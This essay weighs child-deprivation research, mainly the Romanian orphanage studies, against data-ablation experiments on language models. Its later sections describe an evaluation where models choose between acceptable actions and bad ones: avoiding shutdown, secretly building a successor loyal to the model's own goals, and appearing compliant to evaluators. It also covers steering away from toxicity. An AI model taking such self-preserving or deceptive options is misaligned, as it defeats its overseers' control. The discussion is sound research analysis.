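# What child deprivation evidence can and cannot imply about AI training data for values

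## Removing experience from a child and removing data from a model

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act on values that people would endorse, and some people who work on it look to child development for evidence about where values come from. Children who grow up with very little human contact often have lasting difficulty relating to other people. Some writers infer that values must come from experience, and that an AI system will need the right experience too. For a language model, a program that learns by predicting text, experience means training data.

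A hypothetical child enters a Romanian orphanage within weeks of her birth and leaves it for a family at the age of two. Staff feed and change her, but a few caregivers look after many children and nobody gives her much individual attention. Psychologists call this institutional rearing. The developers of a hypothetical language model delete from its training text every passage about how people treat one another and what they owe each other. If the child has trouble with friendship and trust at fifteen, what can we conclude about the model?

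### Studying deprived children

A deprivation study follows a child or an animal that grew up without some normal part of its experience. Researchers may no longer deprive children on purpose, though rulers reportedly have. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) retells the story of the emperor Frederick II, who had infants raised without any speech to find out whether they would speak Hebrew, Latin, Greek or their mothers' language. Modern researchers have to study children whom others have already deprived, and their studies differ mostly in how many rival explanations they can rule out.

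The best-known studies are of single cases. In November 1970 the authorities in Los Angeles County took charge of a thirteen-year-old girl whom researchers call Genie. Her father had kept her tied up in a dark room since she was about twenty months old and had forbidden the family to speak to her. She never fully acquired a first language. But her father also starved and beat her, and a paediatrician had raised the possibility of brain damage when she was fourteen months old, before the confinement began. With one child and no comparison, nobody can tell how much of the outcome was due to hearing so little speech.

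Even the basic facts about feral children are in doubt. No one knows how Victor of Aveyron, captured in France in 1800, came to live in the woods. Serge Aroles, a French surgeon who spent four years checking archives for every reported case between 1304 and 1954, accepted only one as authentic. A single case can refute a sweeping claim, as Genie did by learning some language after age thirteen when supposedly nobody could. But a single case has no controls, so it can't show what caused the outcome.

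Adoption gives researchers more evidence. After the Romanian regime fell in 1989, British families adopted children from the country's orphanages, and the English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of them, who had spent between 1 and 43 months in institutions. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* describes the comparison group as 52 children adopted within the UK before the age of six months, with no history of deprivation. Since both groups grew up with adoptive parents, adoption itself cannot explain a difference between them.

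Psychiatrists call this a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control separate the exposure from the factors that usually accompany it. Thapar and Rutter (2019), in *Do natural experiments have an important future*, list the problems that normally arise without one. For orphanages, the problems are roughly these. Parents may have given a child up because it was already disabled (reverse causation). Poverty may have both harmed the child and put it in the orphanage (confounding). Or the healthiest children may have left first, so that those who stayed longest were the worst off to begin with (selection bias). In Romania the children entered so young, and so few left before 1989, that Thapar and Rutter regard selection and reverse causation as essentially removed. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* puts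 the mean age at entry at 0.34 months, or about ten days, so a visible disability is an unlikely reason for admission.

Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019) point out in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* that children were not adopted at random, so the results may not hold for those who stayed behind. Early admission also makes it hard to separate how long the deprivation lasted from how late it ended, because a child who left at thirty months had been in the institution for nearly thirty months.

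Random assignment addresses bias in which children are placed with families. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in April 2001, is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*. The team recruited 136 children from six institutions, with an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat. Half went to foster families the project had found and trained, and half stayed in care as usual. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports that the team screened 187 children and excluded 51 on medical grounds, and that the two groups did not initially differ significantly in sex, birth weight, age or the share of their lives spent in an institution. Random assignment should also balance unmeasured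 differences between the groups, which an adoption study can't guarantee.

The trial has limits. The researchers did not interfere with later decisions about the children, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* notes that children in both groups changed placements over the years. Some of those assigned to institutional care ended up in families, so the measured gap between the groups probably understates the effect of staying in an institution throughout. The children were also randomised only after they had entered institutions, so the project's comparison with 72 Bucharest children who had always lived with their own families is observational. Strictly speaking, the randomised comparison is evidence about restoring experience to children who had been deprived of it.

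None of these designs isolates the factor that mattered. An orphanage deprives a child of conversation, play, touch and a stable caregiver all at once, and many of the Romanian adoptees were also malnourished and ill when they arrived in Britain.

### Taking text away from a model

Researchers can remove one ingredient from a model's training and leave the others alone. The obvious place to do this is pretraining, the long first stage. The model works through an enormous body of text, the corpus, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the right tokens become slightly more probable. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the pretrained model as an extremely powerful auto-complete tool. Midtraining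 continues this process on a smaller and usually better set of text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations, people's or other models' preferences between answers, or rewards.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much data each stage of training uses. Its models, which are small by current standards, have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Post-training used about 2 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of answers with one answer in each pair marked as better.

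A data ablation compares a model trained on everything with a model trained on everything except one kind of text. Removing that text is called filtering, and it can be done to whole documents or single words. Developers mostly use filtering for purposes other than ablation. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives the example of a model that should help with biology research but not with making bioweapons.

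Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about AIs that misbehave, so they filtered discussion of AI systems out of the pretraining data. The filter flagged 9.3% of the text. They replaced it with repeats of the remaining documents, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens. In a test that offered an AI assistant a choice between an acceptable action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Apart from chance variation between training runs, only the missing text and the repeats that replaced it can explain the difference. An orphanage, by contrast, reduces the total amount of a child's experience as well as changing its kind, and no one can replace the missing experience with a neutral substitute.

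Warstadt and Bowman already use "deprivation experiment" as another name for an ablation study. They define an advantage as anything in the learner or its surroundings that makes it more likely to acquire what is being studied. To test whether an advantage is necessary, an experimenter removes it and sees whether the learner still succeeds. In their toy example, the experimenter removes from the training data every sentence with clauses nested three deep, then checks whether the model still notices a wrong verb ending in such a sentence. But they use models to learn about children, whereas the alignment argument uses evidence about children to draw conclusions about models, and that inference needs its own justification.

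### What "having values" covers

Suppose a hospital patient dies because a nurse gave him the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle. Moral knowledge is knowing what people count as right and wrong, such as that killing is wrong and that carelessness with medicines is a fault. Moral judgement is applying that knowledge to the case and seeing that the nurse, who trusted the label, is much less to blame than a nurse who knew what was in the bottle and gave it anyway. Now suppose the hospital pharmacist realises that he mislabelled the bottle and that nobody else knows. Whether he admits it depends on his moral motivation, since he can have full moral knowledge and judgement and still keep quiet.

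A model could do the pharmacist's job of keeping the stock records, with a score that falls whenever it reports an error. It may correctly explain why errors should be reported and assign blame in the nurse's case, yet leave its own error out of the log. Here, a model's "motivation" means only what it chooses to do, as distinct from what it can say. Whether it experiences being moved by a reason is a separate question that does not affect the argument below.

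The distinction matters because a model could acquire the three at different points in training. On moral knowledge, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for internal representations of five kinds of moral concern from a theory in moral psychology. All five were already present and distinguishable after pretraining, and post-training selectively altered them. On judgement, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm to search for the most coherent set of moral verdicts in models that had only been pretrained, without using human labels. Further training on those verdicts worked at least as well as training on human ones. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 200 acceptable and 200 unacceptable scenarios, and every model scored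 the acceptable ones higher overall.

None of this settles what a model will do. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) treats a model's stated values as shallow and easy to remove, so it tests how its models act under pressure.

Nelson and colleagues' list of outcomes for which the age of placement mattered in Bucharest includes language, IQ, attachment, social skills and stress hormones, but no test of moral knowledge or moral judgement. Anyone who uses evidence from orphanages to argue about "values" has to say which of the three they mean and find a study that measured it.

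### The inference and its five versions

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of future AI systems that would learn the way the brain does, observes that people from very different cultures and religions end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. As more extreme evidence that childhood environment matters, he cites feral children and a Romanian orphanage. He concludes that intervening in the "childhood" of such an AI system is worth considering. But he thinks a good upbringing would achieve little without something like human social instincts already in place, and he is not writing about today's language models.

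Aydin and colleagues propose bringing up a language model "much like a child", by rewriting its training corpus as the experiences of a single "I" who reads *Moby Dick* or learns about forestry from a kind grandfather. They concede in a footnote that such comparisons should not be pushed too far, but argue that humans are the only example we have of aligning a generally intelligent organism. *Nature &lt; Nurture for AIs* begins by imagining an AI with a loving mother and peers to play with. It argues that, once an AI is capable enough, its training data and procedure matter more than its hardware and architecture.

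At least five different conclusions about models can hide behind the phrase "values come from experience":

1. Social data is necessary. A model that never sees how people treat one another can't acquire human values.
2. Social data is sufficient. A model that sees enough of it will acquire human values without needing anything else.
3. Social data must come early. Aydin and colleagues want values in the corpus from the first token, because by the time of post-training the window for robust alignment "may already have closed".
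4. A model without social data would fail in the way that deprived children fail, with a recognisably similar pattern of problems.
5. The human case tells us how much social data a model needs. Warstadt and Bowman put the language input of a ten-year-old at around 100 million words, against 200 billion for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On this view a child's share, or some fixed multiple of it, would be the target.

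These don't stand or fall together. Byrnes, for one, accepts something like the first for brain-like systems and rejects the second.

### Three claimed differences

The usual reply to all five is that models are not children, and it normally rests on three claims. The first is that models suffer no developmental damage. According to Nelson and colleagues, a young brain's circuits form badly when it doesn't receive the instructions it needs. If that is right, neglect changes the brain a child learns with, as well as leaving a gap in her knowledge. A model trained without any moral text has the same number of parameters as one trained with it, and appears to lack only information.

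Another claim is that models have no sensitive periods, stretches of development in which an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would have later. A child's brain matures on its own schedule, whereas a model's developers decide how strongly each stage of training changes it and can train it again. *Lost but not erased* (2026) uses this control. It compares international adoptees, who seem to forget their birth language completely, with neural speech models whose rate of learning the experimenters could hold constant, so maturation could not explain any traces of a first language that remained in the models.

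The last claim concerns innate drives, which are sources of reward or aversion that exist before learning and steer it. A baby doesn't have to be taught to want company or to mind being left alone. A language model starts pretraining with random parameters and one objective, predicting the next token, which doesn't reward kind acts more than cruel ones.

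## What deprived children lose and what they keep

Deprivation harmed the children in the Romanian studies unevenly. Many of those who had spent more than six months in an institution grew up overfriendly with strangers, inattentive, or awkward in conversation and absorbed in narrow interests. Most of the children with a very low IQ at six no longer had one by their twenties. Conduct disorder, the diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking, stayed uncommon. It is harder to say whether the children came to care less about other people, partly because the studies were designed mainly to measure psychiatric symptoms.

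### Strangers, conversation and attention

Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) report on the English and Romanian Adoptees study in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*. They compared UK adoptees with two groups of Romanian adoptees: 98 who had spent more than six months in an institution and 67 who had spent less time or none. They assessed everyone at 6, 11 and 15, and about three quarters of the original group again at 22 to 25. The 67 did about as well as the UK adoptees at most ages and on most measures, and the lasting problems were almost all among the 98.

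One characteristic problem in deprived children is disinhibited social engagement, which *Disinhibited social engagement and reactive attachment behaviours in children* describes as overly friendly or affectionate behaviour towards unfamiliar adults, with little reticence in new places. (Neglected children can also show the reverse, reactive attachment disorder, in which they withdraw and have trouble accepting comfort.) The English team asked parents whether their child was too friendly with strangers, made intrusive remarks to people the child had just met, or seemed unaware of social boundaries. Nelson and colleagues trace observations of this overfriendliness to work from the late 1940s and 1950s on institutionalised children who could not form deep ties with an adoptive parent. In their twenties, the long-stay adoptees still had more of it than the UK adoptees, although specialists had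 regarded it as a problem of childhood.

A young woman who asks a stranger about his divorce is showing interest in people. She may not know the convention she is breaking, or she may know it and fail to hold back. Three interview questions to a parent can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be a gap in what she had learned.

Some of the children also looked autistic. Michael Rutter, the psychiatrist who started the study, and his colleagues judged that 20 of them met the full diagnostic criteria, and another eight scored above the cut-off on a screening questionnaire. All 28 had spent more than six months in an institution, according to *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023). They made up more than a quarter of the children in the study who had stayed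 that long. Rutter called the condition quasi-autism because it differed from the autism usually seen in clinics. The children were unusually quick to approach other people, boys did not outnumber girls as they normally do, and the symptoms seemed to be fading between the ages of four and six.

The autistic difficulties continued into adulthood in the 2023 follow-up, which covered 26 of the 28 and left out two with biological risk factors such as foetal alcohol syndrome. Communication had become somewhat worse and repetitive behaviour somewhat better. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, adds that the communication trouble lay mainly in unusual use of language. Difficulties with social reciprocity, the give and take of dealing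 with others, were milder and tended to decline. Long-stay adoptees who fell short of the threshold also had some autistic symptoms, so the 28 were the severe end of a continuum.

The 2023 paper calls it highly improbable that Romanian families had given up children who were already autistic, given how young the children were at entry. The possibility arises because ordinary autism is strongly heritable. *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* (Bölte, Girdler and Marschik, 2018) concludes more cautiously that a causal role for extreme, persistent deprivation "cannot be dismissed".

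The other large difference was in attention. Among long-stay adoptees, 19% met the criteria for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) at fifteen and 29.3% did as young adults. In *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant*, Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues (2016) put the rates among UK and short-stay adoptees combined at 5.6% and 3.8%. Of the adoptees who had ADHD at fifteen, 70% still met the full criteria in adulthood, compared with as few as 20% of other child patients. Most of the adoptees with ADHD had trouble concentrating but were not especially hyperactive.

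### Recovery and adult life

Low IQ did not persist as the social problems did. At six and eleven, many more long-stay adoptees than UK adoptees had an IQ below 80, but by young adulthood the rates no longer differed. This doesn't mean that the groups became identical. In Kennedy and colleagues' figures, the average adult IQ was about 103 for the low-deprivation group and 93 to 96 for the long-stay adoptees, a gap on the edge of statistical significance. Still, a child can recover a great deal intellectually while the social problems remain. Nelson and colleagues describe earlier studies in which IQ scores returned to normal but most of the children still had seriously disturbed attachments.

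The number who recovered depends on what counts as recovery. Of the 72 long-stay adoptees assessed as adults, 15 had never met the criteria for any problem, and 18 had met the criteria for at least one at every assessment from age six onwards. The other 39, more than half, had a problem at some ages but not at others. Affected people rarely shared the same combination of difficulties over time, so there is no single profile of a deprived child to compare a model with.

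At age six, depression and anxiety were no more common among long-stay adoptees than in the other groups, but by their mid-twenties their rate of emotional problems was three to four times as high. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* (2020) traces much of this to a chain of events in which early developmental problems led to unemployment and poor friendships, and these led to low mood. An adult outcome may therefore result only indirectly from whatever the orphanage failed to provide.

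The adult circumstances that Sonuga-Barke and colleagues recorded show how selective the harm was:

| | UK adoptees | Romanian, under 6 months | Romanian, over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 14.3% | 10.0% | 36.1% |
| No qualifications beyond school exams at 16 | 19.0% | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| Used mental health services between 15 and 23 | 9.5% | 22.9% | 43.1% |
| Reported a good relationship with their parents | 50.0% | 60.5% | 68.1% |

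The difference in the last row is in the opposite direction from the others, but it is not statistically significant, so it does not show that neglect improves family life. Still, there is no sign in it that long-stay adoptees became unable to love or trust the people who raised them. Only one adoption in the study broke down.

The 26 adults who had been quasi-autistic as children are a harder test because their lives had gone worst. Nearly 60% were unemployed, more than 40% were on the disability register, and only 57% had ever had a romantic relationship, against about 87% of the other adoptees. However, their average scores were no lower than anyone else's on a 25-item questionnaire about their parents, which includes ten items on mutual trust. They also did not differ significantly in life satisfaction or self-esteem. These self-reports from a small group could miss a modest difference,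 but a general inability to form bonds should have shown up.

### Callous-unemotional traits

Callous-unemotional traits are a lack of guilt, remorse and empathy, and little concern for others. Of the things the Romanian teams measured, these traits come closest to moral motivation. Researchers usually measure them with a 24-item questionnaire, scored from 0 to 72, that a parent, a teacher or the young person fills in. The score reflects that person's opinion of the child's character, which may not match how the child acts when being kind means giving something up.

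Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, reviewed 22 studies of people who had lived in foster homes, residential care or institutions, and found that callous and unemotional traits were consistently raised on average. They also stress that these traits can change and don't necessarily lead to psychopathy, and that many children in care show as much empathy and helpful behaviour as others their age. If callousness came simply from missing experience, it should increase with time spent without a family. Two studies tested this, one of them on the English and Romanian adoptees, and found no significant association with time in care, although differences in the quality of care may have hidden one.

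Callousness also has more than one cause. In some people it seems to reflect an inherited weakness in emotional response. Others start out emotionally reactive and learn to switch off their feelings after abuse, neglect or violence. These children have developed a defence, which is different from never having acquired concern for others, and a high questionnaire score alone does not distinguish the two.

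The strongest evidence that care matters comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the randomised trial of foster care against care as usual. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) assessed 95 of the randomised children and 50 of the comparison children when they were nearly thirteen. Those with a history of institutional care scored significantly higher on callous-unemotional traits than those without.

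In the randomised comparison, average callousness scores did not differ significantly between the foster care and usual-care groups. But children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above a high cut-off, which Pasalich and colleagues report as two standard deviations above the sample's mean. In a bell-shaped distribution only about one child in forty would score that high, so with 95 children the ratio probably rests on a few cases. At the same cut-off, children who had lived in institutions did not differ significantly from those who had not, which is odd if the cut-off marks the point where deprivation does harm. The effect of foster care was stronger in boys, whose scores were significantly lower if they had been assigned to it. The trial suggests that foster care protected some boys from becoming markedly callous, but gives much weaker evidence that it helped the average child.

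According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary, the researchers filmed caregivers with children at 30 and 42 months and rated the caregivers' warmth and their response to the child's distress. Among boys, responsiveness to distress at 42 months statistically accounted for part of foster care's benefit at age twelve, and warmth did not. In *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous-unemotional traits*, Wright, Hill and colleagues (2018) give a reason to expect this: an adult who responds sensitively to a child's distress may help her learn to respond to other people's emotions. But the study randomized only where the children lived, not how responsive their caregivers were, so some other feature of the responsive homes could explain that part of the benefit.

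If the explanation is right, how an adult treated the child when she was upset made the difference. That would weaken a simple analogy with training data, because even a detailed description of comfort might not have the same effect.

By contrast, the project's later work on irritability found that foster care lowered the average score for boys and girls together. At sixteen, on a scale from 0 to 12, the average was 3.82 after usual care, 2.59 after foster care and 1.29 among children who had never been in an institution. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* also reports that staff completed the "parent" form for teenagers in group care. If the team did the same for the callousness questionnaire, part of the difference between the groups could come from who did the rating.

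In *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012) tested whether callousness and antisocial behaviour can occur separately in the English and Romanian adoptees. Pasalich and colleagues report that when the severely deprived adoptees were fifteen, their parents' ratings were above the suggested cut-off for elevated callous–unemotional traits, but their own ratings were not. After allowing for IQ and ADHD, neither set of ratings was significantly associated with a diagnosis of conduct disorder. In Bucharest, however, twelve-year-olds whose parents rated them as callous did have more conduct problems.

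By young adulthood the raised scores were confined to part of the group. Kennedy and colleagues give an average of 26.0 for adoptees with little or no deprivation, 26.7 for long-stay adoptees without ADHD and 35.8 for long-stay adoptees with it. The 41 long-stay adults without ADHD therefore scored about the same on average as people who had barely been deprived, and the 17 with ADHD account for nearly all the excess. Those 17 also had many more autistic symptoms. A parent may well describe an inattentive, inexpressive young man as uncaring when he is mostly failing to notice things or to show what he feels, and the questionnaire results can't rule this out.

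Behaviour is better evidence than impressions of character, and Sonuga-Barke and colleagues asked about dishonesty, fighting and defiance. When the children were six, parents reported no more of these problems in the long-stay group than in the UK adoptees, but by young adulthood they reported significantly more. The long-stay adoptees' own answers did not differ significantly from those of the UK adoptees at any age. The parents may have noticed behaviour their children would not admit, or years of other difficulties may have biased their judgement. Either way, a difference that parents did not report at six, but did report after a hard adolescence, does not look like the result of the orphanage permanently preventing moral learning.

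### Condemning accidents

In *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018) directly tested how deprived young people reason about right and wrong, which the evidence above does not show. They compared 35 boys from an institution in Cali, Colombia, with 22 boys of similar age and schooling who lived with their biological families. The participants were 12 to 19 years old.

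In the first task, the boys read stories in which a person either meant to cause harm or did not, and either caused it or did not. This gave four versions of a story: no harm, accidental harm, attempted harm that fails, and intentional harm. The boys rated each version from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible). Accidental harm is the kind of case that matters here, such as when a nurse gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle.

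The institutionalised boys judged accidental harm less permissible than the other boys did, but the groups did not differ significantly on intentional harm, attempted harm or harmless acts. The institutionalised boys rated an accident that hurt someone as worse than a failed attempt to hurt someone, while the other boys rated the failed attempt as worse. In a second task, which used short animated scenes, the institutionalised boys also wanted more punishment for accidental harm than the other boys did. The groups did not differ significantly in how sad they said they felt for the victim.

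The institutionalised boys condemned deliberate harm as the other boys did, which suggests that they did not lack moral values. Their judgement differed when they had to weigh a bad outcome against an innocent intention, which takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. On a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, the institutionalised boys averaged 7.8 out of 17 and the others 10.1, and boys with lower scores tended to judge accidents more harshly. Similarly, four-year-olds tend to give outcomes more weight than intentions, and between about five and eleven, children increasingly excuse people who meant no harm.

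Baez and colleagues' explanation is plausible but unproven. The eyes test may measure emotion recognition more than theory of mind. The institutionalised boys also did worse on executive functions, the skills of holding things in mind and suppressing a first response. When the researchers controlled for those skills, the boys were no longer significantly worse at telling accidents from deliberate acts, but they still rated accidents more harshly. Some of the boys had been physically or psychologically abused at home. A boy who has often heard "it was an accident" from someone who hurt him has reason to discount that excuse, however well he understands what other people are thinking.

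The study included 57 boys and no girls, and did not assign anyone at random. It found no significant difference in empathic concern, but a sample this small could miss a moderate one. The largest problem for the comparison with Romania is that the boys entered the institution late, at ten and a half on average and none before the age of three. They did not spend their infancy in an orphanage, so their results cannot show what the Romanian studies left unmeasured.

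### Sharing, helping and trust

Stories and questionnaires cannot show whether a person will give something up to help someone. An experimenter could find out more by giving an adolescent some money and letting him decide how much to give a stranger, or by arranging for someone to need help when nobody else is watching. The adult follow-up of the English and Romanian adoptees includes no such test among its six main outcomes, and Humphreys and colleagues relied on caregivers' ratings of callousness.

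The indirect evidence is mixed. In one study from the review of alternative care, maltreated boys in government housing whom teachers rated as more callous also behaved less helpfully. Both measures are judgements about the same boys, so they don't show whether boys in care help less than others. On moral reasoning, Baez and colleagues cite a 1998 comparison of delinquent, orphaned and other Brazilian adolescents as evidence that social deprivation impairs moral development. But delinquency and loss of parents are very different histories, and neither isolates the effect of a lack of early care. The Romanian adoptees' answers about mutual trust concern parents they had known for twenty years. Those answers don't show how much the adoptees trust strangers, and the overfriendly adoptees might well trust strangers too much.

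The deprived children acquired enough ordinary moral and social understanding for most of them to live with families, and many formed close relationships, though particular abilities stayed impaired. They also always had some social experience. They lived among staff and other children in the orphanages, and the adoptees then spent two decades in mostly stable and supportive homes. The evidence therefore doesn't show that children without social experience end up without values, and it can't show what a person who had met nobody would value.

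The English team's established list of deprivation-specific problems consists of quasi-autism, disinhibited social engagement, ADHD and cognitive impairment. All four concern how a person thinks, attends or deals with others, and someone with any of them could still be kind. In 2016, Kennedy and colleagues proposed that researchers consider adding callous-unemotional traits, citing their results from adulthood and age fifteen, but they had too few cases to test formally whether the problems form a single syndrome. Anyone who cites the Romanian orphanages as evidence about values is relying mostly on that proposal and on results from a group of twelve-year-old boys in Bucharest.

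## What language models lose when social or moral text is removed

Researchers who remove text from a language model's training data have so far chosen narrow targets. One team filtered out discussion of AI systems, another compared models trained with and without posts from an abusive internet forum, and several left out everything written after a certain year. No one appears to have published an experiment that removes moral or social text in general, so the evidence on missing moral data comes from these cases.

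A language model must assign a probability to every possible next word, even on a subject missing from its training data, and it derives those probabilities from the rest of that data. How a model fails when text is removed therefore depends heavily on what remains in the corpus.

### Removing, replacing and adding

A developer worried about stories in which card players cheat could delete them and either train on less text or repeat other documents to make up the length. The model would then read nothing about cheating. She could instead replace them with stories from a time and place where people admired a clever cheat, and the model would learn a different view of cheating rather than no view. Or she could keep the stories and add others in which a player is tempted to cheat but decides against it, which would give the model more information about cheating than the original stories alone.

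Removing text from training data resembles child deprivation only when nothing replaces the text. Even children in an orphanage don't experience pure removal, because they lose conversation with an attentive adult but have the company of other neglected children instead.

### Filtering out talk of AI

Tice and colleagues directly compared removing text about AI with adding it. Besides the model without talk of AI and its unfiltered counterpart, they trained two more versions on extra text about AI systems. One stage of their blocklist filter caught general discussion of AI, and the other caught hostile mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. They also applied the filter to the midtraining data, where it flagged 7.9% of the text.

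The two additional versions kept all the ordinary text and added documents amounting to about 1% of the total. Existing language models wrote these nearly 15 million documents in formats including news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Documents in one set show an AI system behaving badly in a high-stakes situation, while those in the other show it behaving well and explain why it rejected the alternative.

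The test has 4,174 questions, each with two options. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always brings survival, resources or freedom from oversight, which would be useful to a system with almost any goals. The team told each model that it was an AI assistant and recorded how often it chose the bad option, averaging over several wordings and both orders of the options.

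| Training text | Questions matched to the extra documents | Questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Talk of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents dealt with the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents per question in each set. The fall from 45% to 9% therefore comes partly from training on the situations being tested. But the team held back the other 1,503 questions, and the good examples worked just as well on those, while the bad examples had no effect.

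Adding good examples worked much better than deleting the existing discussion, even though the model given good examples was also trained on all the bad ones. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their good examples show an AI considering the bad action before rejecting it, whereas the filtered model was trained on almost no text about an AI in that situation.

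It is unclear where the filtered model's improvement came from. Its corpus had very little text about AI but still included what people write about lying to an employer or seizing power, so the model presumably relied on that. If so, the experiment shows the effect of removing moral text about AI while keeping moral text about people, which is very different from removing all moral text.

The unfiltered model's 45% is close to no preference, so it would be a stretch to call it a tendency to misbehave. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, as would one that always picked the first option, because the team averaged over both orders. The wording can also reveal which option is bad. In the question about the successor, the bad option includes making the new system "appear to evaluators" to follow its specification. A model could learn to avoid answers that mention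 deception and still deceive someone halfway through a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured propensities, not whether a model would act on them, and their models are too weak for realistic tasks with tools. They also could not afford to repeat the training with different random starting points, so their error bars reflect variation across question wordings but not across training runs.

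Still, the differences persisted after all four models went through the same post-training. When the team then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained with added good examples. Adding those examples only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Oddly, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a lot of exposure to a behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training.

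### Leaving out abuse

That suggestion comes from an experiment on abusive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained two models on each mixture.

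They expected the clean model to be harder to correct, because of the way networks store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity. It has far more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length one. At 0, an engineer can push the model away from the concept without disturbing anything else. Near 1, pushing on it also pushes hard on some other concept. With N concepts in M dimensions, the most entangled concept can't fall below √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 for the 12 concepts and 4 dimensions of their toy model. In that toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data started out more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement dropped towards the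 average as they gave it more data. If abuse is rare in a clean corpus, the model may store it on top of something unrelated and useful.

To test this, they tried several ways of making the real models less toxic. One was a plain instruction in the prompt. Another was steering, which finds the 30 components whose activity best distinguishes toxic from harmless text and shifts that activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. They also tried preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

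An automatic rater then scored the models' continuations from 0 to 100 for toxicity on 3,000 prompts from each of two benchmarks. ToxiGen contains text about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences chosen to draw out abuse. The last two columns of the table give the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. A higher loss means the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

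| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
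| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after every correction it was the less toxic of the two. With steering, this benefit began to shrink once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

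Comparing the two models at the same steering strength exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, though, because medium and strong steering damage it more than the clean model. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, which leave nearly the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). The 4chan model is then far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82), but the clean model is slightly less toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (13.33 against 14.28). The preference training results are more convincing evidence of an advantage, since that training damages the two models about equally and the 4chan model does much better on both benchmarks. The steered 4chan model was also somewhat more resistant to adversarial prompts, which drew harmful text from it 38.5% of the time, against 46% for the steered clean model. Without steering, these prompts worked on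 both models at least 80% of the time.

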